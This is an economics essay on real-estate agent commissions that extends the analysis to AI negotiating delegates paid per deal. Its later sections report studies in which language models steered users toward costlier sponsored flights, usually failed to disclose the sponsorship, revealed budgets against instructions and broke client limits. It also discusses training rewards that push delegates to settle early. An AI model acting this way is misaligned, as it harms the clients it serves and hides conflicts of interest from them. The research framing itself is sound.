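With a flat fee due at the sale, the agent gains nothing from a better offer and recommends the first one. Paying the fee in advance would remove the reason to hurry, but the agent could then save $200 a week by doing nothing. Nadel says people pay hourly rates to other professionals who prepare a home for sale, but an hourly rate would reward an agent for delay. Flat-fee brokers largely avoid these problems by selling the MLS listing and leaving the decisions to the owner.

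Doubling the percentage commission makes the agent wait for better offers, which raises the price by about $4,800. But the agent's pay rises by about $4,700 and the client waits longer, so the client ends up roughly $200 worse off than under the usual contract.

A much larger share would bring the agent's advice close to the client's interest. The Overcoming Bias post *Real Real Estate Agents* suggests starting at around 20 percent. That would be about $60,000 on the full price of this house, so a client could afford it only if the agent returned most of the money as a fixed payment. The author accepts that agents would bear more risk and expects them to form firms to share it.

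#### Paying for the price above a benchmark

Nadel's 2026 proposal would give the agent a large share of only the part of the price above a benchmark. According to Real Estate News, the seller would ask competing agents to name a benchmark price for the home, a flat fee, and the share they want of anything above the benchmark. In an example with a benchmark of $300,000, a flat fee of $2,100 and a 20 percent share, the agent earns as much after costs as under the usual commission, and the client keeps $9,600 more.

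The best share for the agent depends on how the cost of waiting is split. Another week costs the agent $200 and the client $500, so by Lazear's argument the agent should get about 29 percent of each extra dollar. At 50 percent, the agent would turn down offers below $314,300, while a sole owner bearing the full $700 would accept $312,500. The agent would then keep the house on the market too long, largely at the client's expense.

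A low benchmark is the easiest way to take advantage of this contract. Lowering it from $300,000 to $280,000 moves $4,000 from the client to the agent without changing the agent's effort or advice, because each dollar above $311,100 still brings the agent 20 cents. The client in the example is still better off than under the usual commission, and would remain so until the benchmark fell to about $252,000. But this depends on offers varying widely, which gives the agent plenty to gain by waiting. If any buyer would pay nearly the same price for the house, the client has no such margin.

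The agent is also the person most likely to know that the benchmark is too low. An appraisal would help if the agent had no say in it. In the comments on *Improving Incentives for Real Estate Agents* (2008), on the blog Michael James on Money, a reader proposed an independent appraisal. The reply was that agents would have an incentive to recommend appraisers whose figures suited them.

Nadel's plan makes agents compete, so an agent who named a benchmark of $280,000 could lose the listing to one who named $300,000. That protects the client from low benchmarks but rewards high ones. An agent might win with a benchmark of $315,000, because the owner would be flattered and the agent would seem to be offering to work for free unless the price was excellent. The possible bonus would then be worth only $62.50 a week on average, less than the $200 that waiting costs, so the agent would accept the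 first offer and collect the flat fee. The client should compare the benchmark with recent sales even when it looks generous.

Agents could also raise the recorded price without helping the client. If the buyer pays $10,000 more and the seller gives $10,000 back toward the buyer's closing costs, the agent's bonus grows by $2,000 and the client gains nothing. A contract would have to base the bonus on the price after such credits, and specify what happens when the whole market rises or when the client pays for a new kitchen after agreeing on the benchmark. Barwick and colleagues cite a similar problem in software sales, where Larkin (2014) found that salespeople timed their deals to exploit a commission rate that rose with sales.

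#### Net listings and buying the house outright

In a net listing, the owner names a sum and the agent keeps everything above it. Miceli and colleagues cite a 1996 model by Yavas in which this arrangement is best both for the broker and for buyers and sellers combined. But the owner's share of the gain depends entirely on the sum named. If the agent in the example persuades the client to ask for $280,000, the house sells for $318,000 on average after ten weeks. The agent keeps $38,000 before costs. The client ends up with $275,000 after paying $500 a week, which is less than under any contract in the table.

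Colwell, Trefzger and Treleven proposed a different way to divide the commission in the early 1990s, which Miceli and colleagues also describe. The total commission would be a percentage of the home's assessed value, whatever the home sold for. A higher price would give the listing agent a larger part of this total and the buyer's agent a smaller part, so each would have a reason to bargain for their own client. But one agent serving both sides would collect the whole commission at any price, and would have no reason to bargain for either.

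Jares, Larsen and Zorn (2000), in *An Optimal Incentive System for Real Estate Agents*, propose that the agent buy the house, with a right to sell it back to the original owner. The agent then keeps the full gain from a higher resale price but can avoid a large loss by returning the house. The purchase price serves as the benchmark, and an agent who knows the market better than the owner can try to set it low. An owner who gets the house back also has to start the sale again, perhaps months later.

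### Why the percentage persists

These proposals have had little visible effect on practice. In 2025, Consumer Policy Center researchers posed as customers and contacted 281 buyers' agents in 26 metropolitan areas, and all of them quoted a percentage (Real Estate News, 2025). Nadel had been criticizing the way commissions are calculated since at least 2005, when he submitted a comment to the Justice Department for its *Competition and Real Estate Workshop*.

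One obstacle is that a benchmark contract exposes the agent to more market risk. Suppose that all offers in the example drop by $15,000, or 5 percent, just after the agent signs. Under the usual commission, the agent's average pay also falls by about 5 percent. Under the contract with a $300,000 benchmark, it falls by nearly 60 percent, from about $5,200 to $2,160, because a bonus is so unlikely that the agent takes the first offer. The client therefore loses the agent's effort when the market is weak. Tying the benchmark to a local price index would solve part of this problem, but the index would not track the value of a single house exactly.

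A more basic obstacle is that clients must know roughly what the house is worth to agree on a benchmark, and many hire an agent to find out. A percentage commission requires no benchmark. Zorn and Larsen suggest that agents may charge a percentage instead of a flat fee because of these information costs, rather than to charge wealthy owners more.

Uniform rates may also have some benefits. Miceli and colleagues cite Levmore's 1993 argument that uniform rates remove agents' incentive to favor houses that pay a higher rate. Sykes replied that uniform rates help sellers find suitable brokers, because a broker cannot get a higher rate by exaggerating how well a home will sell. Both arguments concern differences between clients' contracts, and neither explains why the shared contract should give the agent so little of each additional dollar in the sale price.

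Reputation could reduce the harm from agents' small share of the sale price, since they depend on past clients to recommend them. But a client who accepts $304,000 seldom learns that another month would have brought $315,000. Clients notice quick sales and pleasant service much more easily, so they may recommend agents for the haste that the commission encourages. Reputation also makes new kinds of contracts harder to introduce. In an April 2025 survey cited by HousingWire, 82 percent of homeowners worried that a low-fee broker would not provide everything they needed, and only 42 percent said they would probably or definitely consider one charging 1 or 1.5 percent.

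Steering explains why low rates spread slowly. In Massachusetts, brokerage offices that charged less were much less likely than similar offices to reach the top quarter by commission revenue. Listing agents could still compete by cutting their own half of the commission and leaving the buyer's agent's half unchanged. They might not, because a broker usually needs other brokers to bring buyers, and those brokers can refuse to work with anyone who undercuts the standard rate (research by Hatfield and others, described in Grochulski and Wang, 2025, *Two-sided platforms and the 6 percent real estate broker commission*).

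Under a benchmark contract that pays the listing agent as much as before, the buyer's agent would still get the usual commission and rivals would lose nothing, so neither steering nor such a boycott is a good reason to avoid one. Problems of risk and information better explain why the bonus is missing, and steering better explains the level of the fee.

Grochulski and Wang, economists at the Richmond Fed, offer another explanation for the level of commissions. They treat brokers together as a platform, a business that connects two groups of users. The platform attracts nearly all buyers with free help and contracts that bind them to one agent. Sellers then have little chance of finding a buyer elsewhere, so their realistic alternative is to keep the house. An owner who has to move can rent it out, but loses money to vacancies, management fees, taxes and careless tenants.

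If renting out a $300,000 house would cost its owner 6 percent of its value, the owner would pay up to $18,000 to sell it instead, and the platform charges that full amount. Because the costs of renting out a home rise with its value, the fee is the same percentage for cheap and expensive houses. Better search technology lowers brokers' costs of selling but does not make keeping the house more attractive, so the fee does not fall. In Houston, 96.5 percent of about 2.6 million listings between 1997 and 2019 offered buyers' agents exactly 3 percent.

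The model also predicts higher commission rates where rents are low compared with house prices, because keeping a home to rent out is less attractive there. Grochulski and Wang found this pattern across 77 local markets in 2019. Their assumption that sellers can hardly find buyers elsewhere fits Houston better than Madison, where about a quarter of listings began on a website for owners selling without an agent.

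Grochulski and Wang propose banning exclusive contracts between buyers and agents, so that a buyer who found a home outside the platform would owe the agent nothing. The 2024 settlement requires buyers to sign an agreement with their agent and does not include such a ban. In the model, the ban would lower commissions by giving sellers another way to reach buyers. The model cannot show whether listing agents would give better advice, because Grochulski and Wang assume that every home sells at its market value, whatever the agent does.

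## What the commission arithmetic predicts for AI delegates paid per deal

Some companies now offer AI delegates (AI systems that negotiate or transact for a person) and earn a fee only when a deal goes through. The arithmetic of the listing agent's commission applies to these companies too. A company using software spends far less on another week of waiting than an agent who has to show the house, but it still loses its fee if the other side walks away.

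### Who pays, and for what

Pine's AI contacts phone, internet and other providers to negotiate lower bills. As of mid-2026, clients on its monthly plan paid 20 to 30 percent of the confirmed savings and no fee if there were none, according to Pine's *Pricing & Billing FAQ*. Clients on the annual plan paid no percentage, even on savings above $1,000, because the negotiation used credits included in their subscription. Rocket Money, a comparable service, charges 35 to 60 percent of the first year's savings, though its help page *How do you lower my bill* mentions a team rather than an AI system.

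Ridley, a home-selling platform, combines AI tools with optional help from agents. Its Pro plan costs $3,999 upfront or $5,999 at closing, according to *Ridley Real Estate Reviews 2026* (2026), a comparison by its competitor Beycome that took the prices from Ridley's site in October 2026. If sellers who choose to pay at closing owe nothing without a sale, Ridley earns the same average amount per seller from either option when two-thirds of those homes sell.

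Homa acts as the buyer's agent for home buyers in Florida and Texas. It collects the commission that the seller pays to the buyer's side, keeps a flat fee of about $2,000 and credits the rest to the buyer at closing, its chief executive told CBS News. In some transactions it keeps 1 percent of the price instead, according to FOX 13 News' *AI-powered real estate could save homebuyers thousands on commission fees*. Homa is only partly an AI delegate. Its software analyzes prices, but a human broker negotiates with the seller's side, according to FOX 26 Houston's *AI is enabling some homebuyers to skip the realtor*. Homa also pays local agents by the hour to show homes (Axios' *Homa brings AI-powered homebuying to Texas* (2026)).

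Merchants have paid the fees on purchases made inside chatbots. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users in the United States buy from some online shops without leaving the chat. Merchants paid a small fee on each completed purchase, according to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025). For merchants on Shopify the fee was to be 4 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*.

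OpenAI moved away from this arrangement in March 2026, when it began letting merchants use their own checkouts and focused on helping users find products (*Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*, 2026). In November it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI delegates pay for things with the user's approval. OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026). As of late 2026, the bill negotiators and home-sale services are therefore better examples of pay per deal than the largest chatbot.

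### When waiting is nearly free

The listing agent in the earlier example acts as if waiting cost $13,333 a week. If software could answer buyers and field offers for 10 cents a week, a company earning the same 1.5 percent commission would act as if waiting cost about $7 a week.

That company might even wait too long. In the search example, where offers go up to $320,000, a company that considered only its 10 cents would hold out for about $319,300. The sale would take 55 weeks on average, and the client would pay $500 a week to keep the house. The client would be about $21,600 worse off than under the client's best policy, more than twice the $9,800 the client loses when the human agent sells too quickly.

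A real company would rather have its money sooner. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, delaying the commission by a week costs the company about $4.50, so it would act as if waiting cost roughly $310 a week. It would accept offers above about $315,000, and the sale would take eight weeks instead of the client's preferred six, which would cost the client only a couple of hundred dollars.

The cost of waiting also stays well above zero when people do part of the work. If each home tour cost Homa $50, twenty tours would use up half of a $2,000 fee, so the company would earn the most from buyers who decide quickly.

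A low cost of waiting helps the client only if the company also gains from a better price. Suppose one more call to an internet provider costs a human negotiating service $10 and an AI service 50 cents. At Rocket Money's lowest rate of 35 percent, the human's call pays for itself if it adds about $29 to the expected savings. At a rate of 25 percent, the AI's call needs to add only $2. But on Pine's annual plan the fee doesn't rise with the savings, so even a 50-cent call loses money unless the result makes the client more likely to renew. A flat fee at closing creates the same problem.

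### The risk of losing the deal

Suppose that a buyer has offered $300,000 for a client's house. The delegate can accept, or it can push for $306,000 with a 5 percent risk that the buyer leaves. The client's fallback is to sell to someone else for $290,000. Before fees, pushing is worth

0.95 × $306,000 + 0.05 × $290,000 = $305,200

so the client should push. A company that earns 1.5 percent would get $4,500 if its delegate accepted. If the client dismisses the delegate after a breakdown, pushing brings the company only 0.95 × $4,590, or about $4,360 on average, so accepting is more profitable.

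The table compares other arrangements and leaves out the cost of the extra work. The last column gives the highest risk of a breakdown at which pushing is still worthwhile.

| Whose payoff | If the delegate accepts | If the delegate pushes | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client, before fees | $300,000 | $305,200 | 37.5% |
| Company on 1.5%, dismissed after a breakdown | $4,500 | $4,360 | 2.0% |
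| Company on a flat $4,500 at completion, dismissed after a breakdown | $4,500 | $4,275 | None |
| Company on 1.5%, still hired after a breakdown | $4,500 | $4,578 | 37.5% |
| Company on a flat $4,500 at completion, still hired after a breakdown | $4,500 | $4,500 | Indifferent |

If X is the offer on the table, Y the higher price and B the client's fallback, the client should accept a risk of up to

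(Y − X) / (Y − B)

and the limit for a company that earns a percentage and expects dismissal is

(Y − X) / Y

The only difference is that the company counts the client's $290,000 fallback as zero, because it would earn nothing from that later sale. As in Lazear's model, the commission rate does not affect the decision, and the conflict remains even if the delegate's work is free.

If the fee is a percentage, keeping the delegate on after a deal breaks down corrects the problem. At a 5 percent risk of breakdown, pushing is more profitable for the company if it has at least a 64 percent chance of handling the later sale. With a flat fee, keeping the delegate on only makes the company indifferent between pushing and accepting, so any cost of finding another buyer would make accepting more profitable.

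A benchmark contract works in the opposite way. If the company earned $2,100 plus 20 percent of the price above $300,000, and expected to be dismissed if the push failed, it would gain by pushing at any risk of failure up to 36 percent, close to the client's own limit. But if it stayed hired, it would collect the $2,100 even from the $290,000 sale, so it would have nothing to lose by pushing at any risk, and the client would bear the whole loss.

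#### Bills and savings

A share of savings is a benchmark contract with the old bill as the benchmark. Pine said of this arrangement on an older page, *Simple pricing, pay only when it works*, "Our incentives are 100% aligned with yours." That can be exactly right about the risk of losing a deal. Suppose an internet provider offers a discount worth $240 a year, and the delegate could push for $360. If the talks fail, the client saves nothing and Pine earns nothing. Pushing raises the expected gain for both of them as long as the chance of failure is below one-third.

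The client's and the company's interests diverge once the client has an alternative. Suppose the client could save $120 by switching to another provider, and the company takes 25 percent of any negotiated discount but nothing if the client switches. The client should now accept a risk of up to 60 percent, while the company's limit is still one-third.

How the contract measures savings also matters. Rocket Money bases its fee on the first year's savings. A discount of $25 a month for one year would therefore earn it more than a discount of $20 a month for two years, although the client would save $300 with the first and $480 with the second.

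Pine's older page also advertised a 93 percent success rate in negotiations. A delegate that took the first discount a provider offered would have a very high success rate, so the rate is a poor measure of how hard a delegate bargains. It would be more informative to compare the average saving with what other customers of the same provider get.

### How a company's fee could reach the model

A listing agent personally receives the commission, but the fee for an AI model's work goes to the company that runs it. The calculations above therefore show which behavior would be profitable for the company. The model will behave that way only if the company does something that causes it to.

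Training is one way an AI delegate could acquire a bias toward closing deals. Developers often train models by giving a numerical reward for good results. If the reward were 1 for a completed deal and 0 for a breakdown, training would favor the policy of the flat-fee company in the table that expects dismissal, which is to accept whenever pushing carries any risk, even if the delegate's company charged clients a percentage or a monthly subscription. A reward equal to what the client finally gets, including from any later sale, would favor pushing in the example.

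The company also writes the model's instructions. An instruction to reach an agreement within three messages could make a delegate settle early, and an instruction never to risk an acceptable offer would do so more directly. This could happen without anyone at the company intending to harm clients. Suppose the company earns a flat fee per deal and tests two sets of instructions. With the first, 95 percent of negotiations end in a deal, while with the second, 90 percent do, but clients get better prices. A team that keeps whichever version brings in more revenue will choose the first.

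Product design can affect the outcome even when the model's judgment is good. A company could limit the number of calls, give the model no information about the client's fallback, or show the client a large button for accepting an offer and no option to keep negotiating.

Finally, the company chooses which counterparties the delegate can deal with. Suppose a shopping delegate's company earns 4 percent of each sale from participating merchants. Bargaining $5 off a $100 purchase would cost the company 20 cents, while sending the client to a $95 seller that pays no fee would cost it the whole $4 commission. As with buyers' agents in Massachusetts, the company's income depends much more on which deal closes than on the price.

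OpenAI's terms for Instant Checkout are one example of how this route might work. OpenAI stated that the fee did not influence product results and that items with Instant Checkout got no preference in those results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, availability, quality and whether they were the primary seller. OpenAI said this was for the user's experience, and buying in a couple of taps is convenient. Still, enabling the feature also made a merchant liable for the fee, so the ranking could favor paying merchants without using the fee as an input. Comparing rankings at a 4 percent fee and at no fee could separate the effect of convenience from that of revenue.

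### What carries over from housing

The agent's information advantage carries over to AI delegates and may grow. A listing agent knows the recent sales in a few neighborhoods, while a company that has negotiated thousands of internet bills knows what discounts each provider gives, and to whom. A client with one bill can't know that. If the delegate reports that $20 a month is the best available discount, the client is in much the same position as a home seller whose agent recommends accepting an offer.

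Client approval does not solve this. For now, ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check before every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user sees the items and the total and can refuse a bad purchase, but cannot tell from the total whether another seller would have taken less. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time. The delegate would then no longer need to persuade the user to accept a price below the spending limit.

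Clients of AI delegates have one new protection, which is that they can get a second opinion for very little money by giving the same offer and facts to another company's model. A second opinion on a house means paying an appraiser. The second model will still lack information about the best terms the other side would accept and what the first company has learned from earlier deals.

Scarce time may explain why busy agents get worse results, but it should matter much less for AI delegates. Software can run many negotiations at once without one client's case taking attention from another's. A human broker's time can still run short where the broker handles the offers, as at Homa.

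An agent who needs this month's commission to pay the rent has an extra reason to take a safe offer. A company with thousands of deals does not, because it can ignore the risk in any one of them. The company is therefore more willing to take risks than that agent, but in the table it still accepts the $300,000 on a 1.5 percent commission, even though it cares only about its average income.

Unlike most home sales, many AI negotiations are not one-off deals. Pine negotiates with the same providers repeatedly, and its clients may return with next year's bill. If providers learned that Pine's delegate always took the first discount, they could offer smaller ones, so Pine would have a reason to push harder than one fee would justify. But Pine might also go easy on a provider to keep its cooperation. The arithmetic of a single deal can't show which effect is larger.

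### Predictions that can be tested

Researchers studying agents had to compare different houses and could adjust only for the differences their data recorded. With an AI delegate, they can present the same house and buyer hundreds of times and change only the pay. If a delegate pushed in 50 percent of runs under one arrangement and 60 percent under another, about 390 runs of each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Those runs should cover many different houses and buyers, because a model may respond to an accidental feature of one scenario.

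The AI counterpart of an agent selling their own home would be the same model instructed or trained to maximize what the client finally receives. Any shortfall of the delegate paid per deal from that benchmark would correspond to the premium on agent-owned homes, but differences between homes, such as better kitchens, would not confound the comparison.

The arithmetic gives the following predictions. The first four apply to a delegate whose training or instructions make it pursue the company's income.

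1. **Waiting.** A delegate on a percentage, with almost no cost per round, should wait at least as long as the client would want. If it accepts early offers even when waiting carries no risk, the cost of waiting is not the reason, and a training reward for finished deals becomes a more likely one.

2. **Risk.** In the $300,000 example, researchers could set the risk of a breakdown at 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. A delegate that serves the client should push at the first three. One that serves a company on a percentage that expects dismissal should push only at 1 percent, and one that serves a company on a flat completion fee should never push.

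3. **The client's fallback.** At a 20 percent risk, the client should push if the fallback is $290,000 and accept if it is $250,000. A delegate whose company expects dismissal should accept in both cases, because the fallback does not affect its income.

4. **Dismissal and the commission rate.** A promise to keep the delegate on after a breakdown should make a percentage delegate push more often and have little effect on a flat-fee delegate. Raising the percentage from 1.5 to 3 should change nothing if dismissal follows a breakdown.

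5. **The route from fee to model.** If a company changes its fee but keeps the same model, instructions, product design and counterparties, the delegate's behavior should stay the same. If developers switch the training reward from completed deals to the client's proceeds, behavior should change even if the fee doesn't.

6. **Information.** Any shortfall for clients should be larger where prices are hard to look up, such as for an unusual house or a disputed refund, than for a product with the same posted price everywhere.

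7. **Workload.** The number of other clients that a delegate is serving should not affect the result, except where people do part of the work.

An experimenter can test the second, third and fourth predictions by telling a model how it earns its fee. But a model that settles early after reading that it works on commission may only be imitating the commission salespeople described in its training text. That result would show that instructions matter, but not that a company's real fee, which the model may never read about, has any effect.

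Pine's two plans offer a test outside the laboratory. If the fee affects the delegate's behavior, the delegate should make more calls and get larger discounts for clients on the monthly plan than for clients on the annual plan with the same provider and the same bill. Comparing averages could mislead, because clients choose their plan. Someone who expects to save $1,000 has good reason to choose the annual plan, because they would owe $200 to $300 on the monthly one. This would make the annual plan's delegate look better than it is. Pine could avoid the problem by waiving the percentage for a random half of its monthly clients and comparing the discounts the two halves receive.

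## How AI delegates have behaved in negotiations and sales

In experiments where nobody earned a fee from the deal, AI delegates still settled early, overpaid and broke their clients' limits. A delegate that accepts too readily may therefore just be bad at bargaining or too agreeable. An experiment can show that pay per deal is the cause only if it changes the pay and holds everything else constant.

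### Settling early without a fee

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over cars, electronics and real estate. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products and with five budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. The seller's instructions were to maximize profit and never sell below the wholesale cost. The buyer's were to get the lowest possible price and reject anything over budget.

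Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and the gap between the largest and smallest average discount was nearly 9 percentage points. This is partly because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can afford the product only at a discount. But when the budget was 20 percent above the retail price, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than retail. In the conversations Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller then raised the price toward that budget.

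Some models also made deals that their instructions ruled out. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, bought over budget in 11.8 percent of cases and sold below cost in 7.9 percent. GPT-3.5 did each in about 6 percent of cases. For the other seven models, every rate was below 5 percent.

GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models closed many deals at thin margins, much as a delegate paid per completed deal would. GPT-4.1 made 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. But all the sellers had the same goal and none earned a fee, so the difference must come from the models. One explanation, from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), is that developers train chat models on human feedback that rewards politeness and cooperation, which can make a model concede when it should look for a better buyer.

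But conceding quickly does not always produce more deals. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five models over new and used consumer goods. Each side knew only its own reservation price. In two-thirds of the negotiations, some price suited both sides, and the gain to divide was the difference between their reservation prices.

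As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, closing 86 percent of the possible deals and getting 24 percent of the gain in them. OpenAI's o3 conceded most slowly, yet closed 98 percent and got 47 percent of the gain. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price and then came down quickly. This brought it 77 percent of the gain and a deal in nearly 96 percent of cases.

A company paid per deal would therefore have earned more from the tougher buyer, and so would its clients. The conflict between getting a better price and closing the deal matters only once a delegate bargains well enough that pushing harder loses deals. The result may also depend on the instructions. Bergemann and colleagues gave every model detailed bargaining tactics, while Zhu and colleagues kept their prompts brief and found that o3 closed fewer deals than average.

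When no price could suit both sides, the sellers in the 15,000 negotiations still accepted a loss in up to 2.3 percent of cases, depending on the model. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5 percent of cases when the buyer was o3. A tough opponent can therefore push a delegate into a bad deal even when no fee is involved.

### A trial with real owners

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. The delegates negotiated on Slack without asking anyone to approve deals. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the trades from only one run, in which every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

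In two of the other runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, against a median price of only $12.

The employees barely noticed the difference. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had bought and sold for them. Home sellers also seldom learn what they would have gotten by waiting longer.

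Telling a delegate to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. This is weak evidence that such instructions don't help, because the employees chose their own instructions and were too few to rule out a modest effect.

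The delegates followed instructions about style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the delegate kept up the role. It also announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle, the same mistake that led to overpayment in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. It paid $65 for a broken folding bike. The same buyer paid $38 for the same bike when Haiku was selling it.

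*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a much larger test of instructions, a competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts for AI delegates, which took part in about 120,000 negotiations. The prompts differed in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a goal such as closing the deal.

No delegate in Project Deal earned a fee, but the gap between the two models suggests another way a fee could hurt clients. If a company earned 1.5 percent of each sale, using Opus instead of Haiku would bring the client $2.68 more per item and the company 4 cents more. Leaving aside the extra deals that Opus closed, the company would make more money with Haiku if Haiku cost it over 4 cents less per sale. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyzes a theoretical version of this problem in which the client sees only the final result, and the company switches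 from one AI model to another once its share of the result's value passes a threshold.

### Models that work for a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favor the company that runs them over the user. They told 23 models to act as assistants for a flight-booking site that earned a commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favor these sponsors but did not require it. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

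Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

These figures mostly show how far the models comply with a request to favor sponsors. To measure the effect of the commission itself, Wu and colleagues also varied the stated rate between 1, 10 and 20 percent. Most models responded to what the user could afford, but they responded inconsistently to the commission. Wu and colleagues note that models which already recommend the sponsor nearly always can hardly do so more often.

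In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 trials for each combination of commission and user wealth. The table shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | User has $500 | User has $5,000 | User has $50,000 | User has $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
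| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

On a $1,350 ticket, the site would earn $13.50 at the lowest commission rate and $270 at the highest, yet the model recommended the sponsor an average of 63 or 64 percent of the time regardless of the rate. It could have recommended the sponsor much more often to the poorest users as the commission rose, but it did not. Human buyers' agents in Massachusetts appeared to respond to a commission difference of only half a percentage point. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but the result fits the argument that a fee affects a model only through what the company does, such as instructing it to favor sponsors.

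#### What the models told users

Wu and colleagues also had users ask to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor, and every model sometimes suggested a sponsored flight. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they left out its price 21 percent of the time and the sponsorship 65 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus, which favored sponsors less than most in the first test, almost never disclosed the sponsorship. How often a model puts the user first is therefore a poor guide to how often it discloses a conflict of interest.

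Instructing a model to serve only the customer usually reduced sponsored recommendations. In the replication by Maier and colleagues, it lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45 to 26 percent. In the original study, however, almost any instruction about whose interests to serve made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsor more often. Even when told to consider only the customer, they often recommended the sponsor more than 90 percent of the time.

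Users got better results when their requests were specific. Maier and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then choose the cheapest acceptable one. Across ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47 percent to 1 percent. The table may have added little, because just telling the model to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule lowered the rate to 2.4 percent.

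The measured size of these effects depends partly on how researchers score the replies. Maier and colleagues had other AI models judge the same 1,000 replies, and the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on the judge. With the added request for a table, the rate was below 2 percent for all three judges.

#### Whether buyers follow the advice

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) compared a travel assistant's sales messages, written by a model given information about the commissions, with plain factual descriptions of the same trips. A second model played the traveler and rated how each message made the trip seem, and a fixed formula turned those ratings into a decision. Among 143 close decisions, the sales messages raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points with one model as the traveler and 3.5 points with another. But the sales messages were also written to persuade,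 so persuasive writing could account for the whole effect, even without the commission information.

Liu's evidence on human buyers comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), in which Salvi and others ran two experiments with 2,012 people choosing e-books. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61 percent of the time when a persuasive AI assistant helped them and 22 percent of the time when they used ordinary search, and most did not notice the steering.

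It is less clear that participants who used the assistant ended up worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) found that, when later offered a dollar in exchange for their book, they were not significantly less likely than other participants to keep it. A book chosen under pressure may still be good, so the loss is less obvious than when someone pays twice as much for a flight.

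These tests are evidence that a model can steer users toward sponsors. Because all of them used fixed prices, they don't show whether a model would bargain less hard to protect a fee.

### Training a delegate to close or to hold out

Bergemann and colleagues came closest to comparing a delegate that closes deals with one that holds out for a better price. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 conducted with itself. They then practiced against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. Bergemann and colleagues describe the first stage as teaching the models to hold out for good terms and the second as teaching them to close the deal.

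The larger model's results as a seller against GPT-4.1 fit that description. Imitation cut its deal rate from 97 to 49 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 99 percent. In completed deals, its share of the gain was 39 percent before training, between 51 and 68 percent after imitation, and 40 percent after reinforcement learning.

Holding out did not help this seller's clients, though. Their average gain, counting failed negotiations, is the share of the gain multiplied by the deal rate. This average started at about 38 percent of what was available, fell to between 25 and 34 percent after imitation, and ended at about 40 percent. The version after imitation had the lowest average of the three, but it would have ranked first if only completed deals were compared.

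When the smaller model was the buyer, the second stage, reinforcement learning, left its clients worse off. Imitation had raised its deal rate from about 54 to 70 percent and its share of the gain from 22 to 41 percent, for an average gain of about 28 percent. Reinforcement learning cut its share to 20 percent, so its clients' average gain would have been lower even if it had closed every deal.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which included the client's share of the gain if there was a deal but added nothing for walking away or for making a deal at a loss. The model had no reason to prefer walking away to taking a loss. This explains why the smaller model, when selling to o3-mini with no profitable deal available, accepted a loss 6.5 percent of the time after reinforcement learning, up from 0.25 percent after imitation.

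The reward is a weaker explanation for the buyer's smaller share. When a profitable deal was possible, walking away brought the model no reward and the client no gain, so this part of the reward rose and fell with the client's average gain. A model that maximized it would not have given up half its share. Something else in the training must have contributed, such as practice against a single opponent. The two stages also used different methods and training examples, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of a reward for closing.

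*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a reward without this flaw. A buyer's delegate scores 1 if it gets the price down to the seller's cost and 0 if it spends the client's whole budget. It scores lower for going over budget than for walking away.

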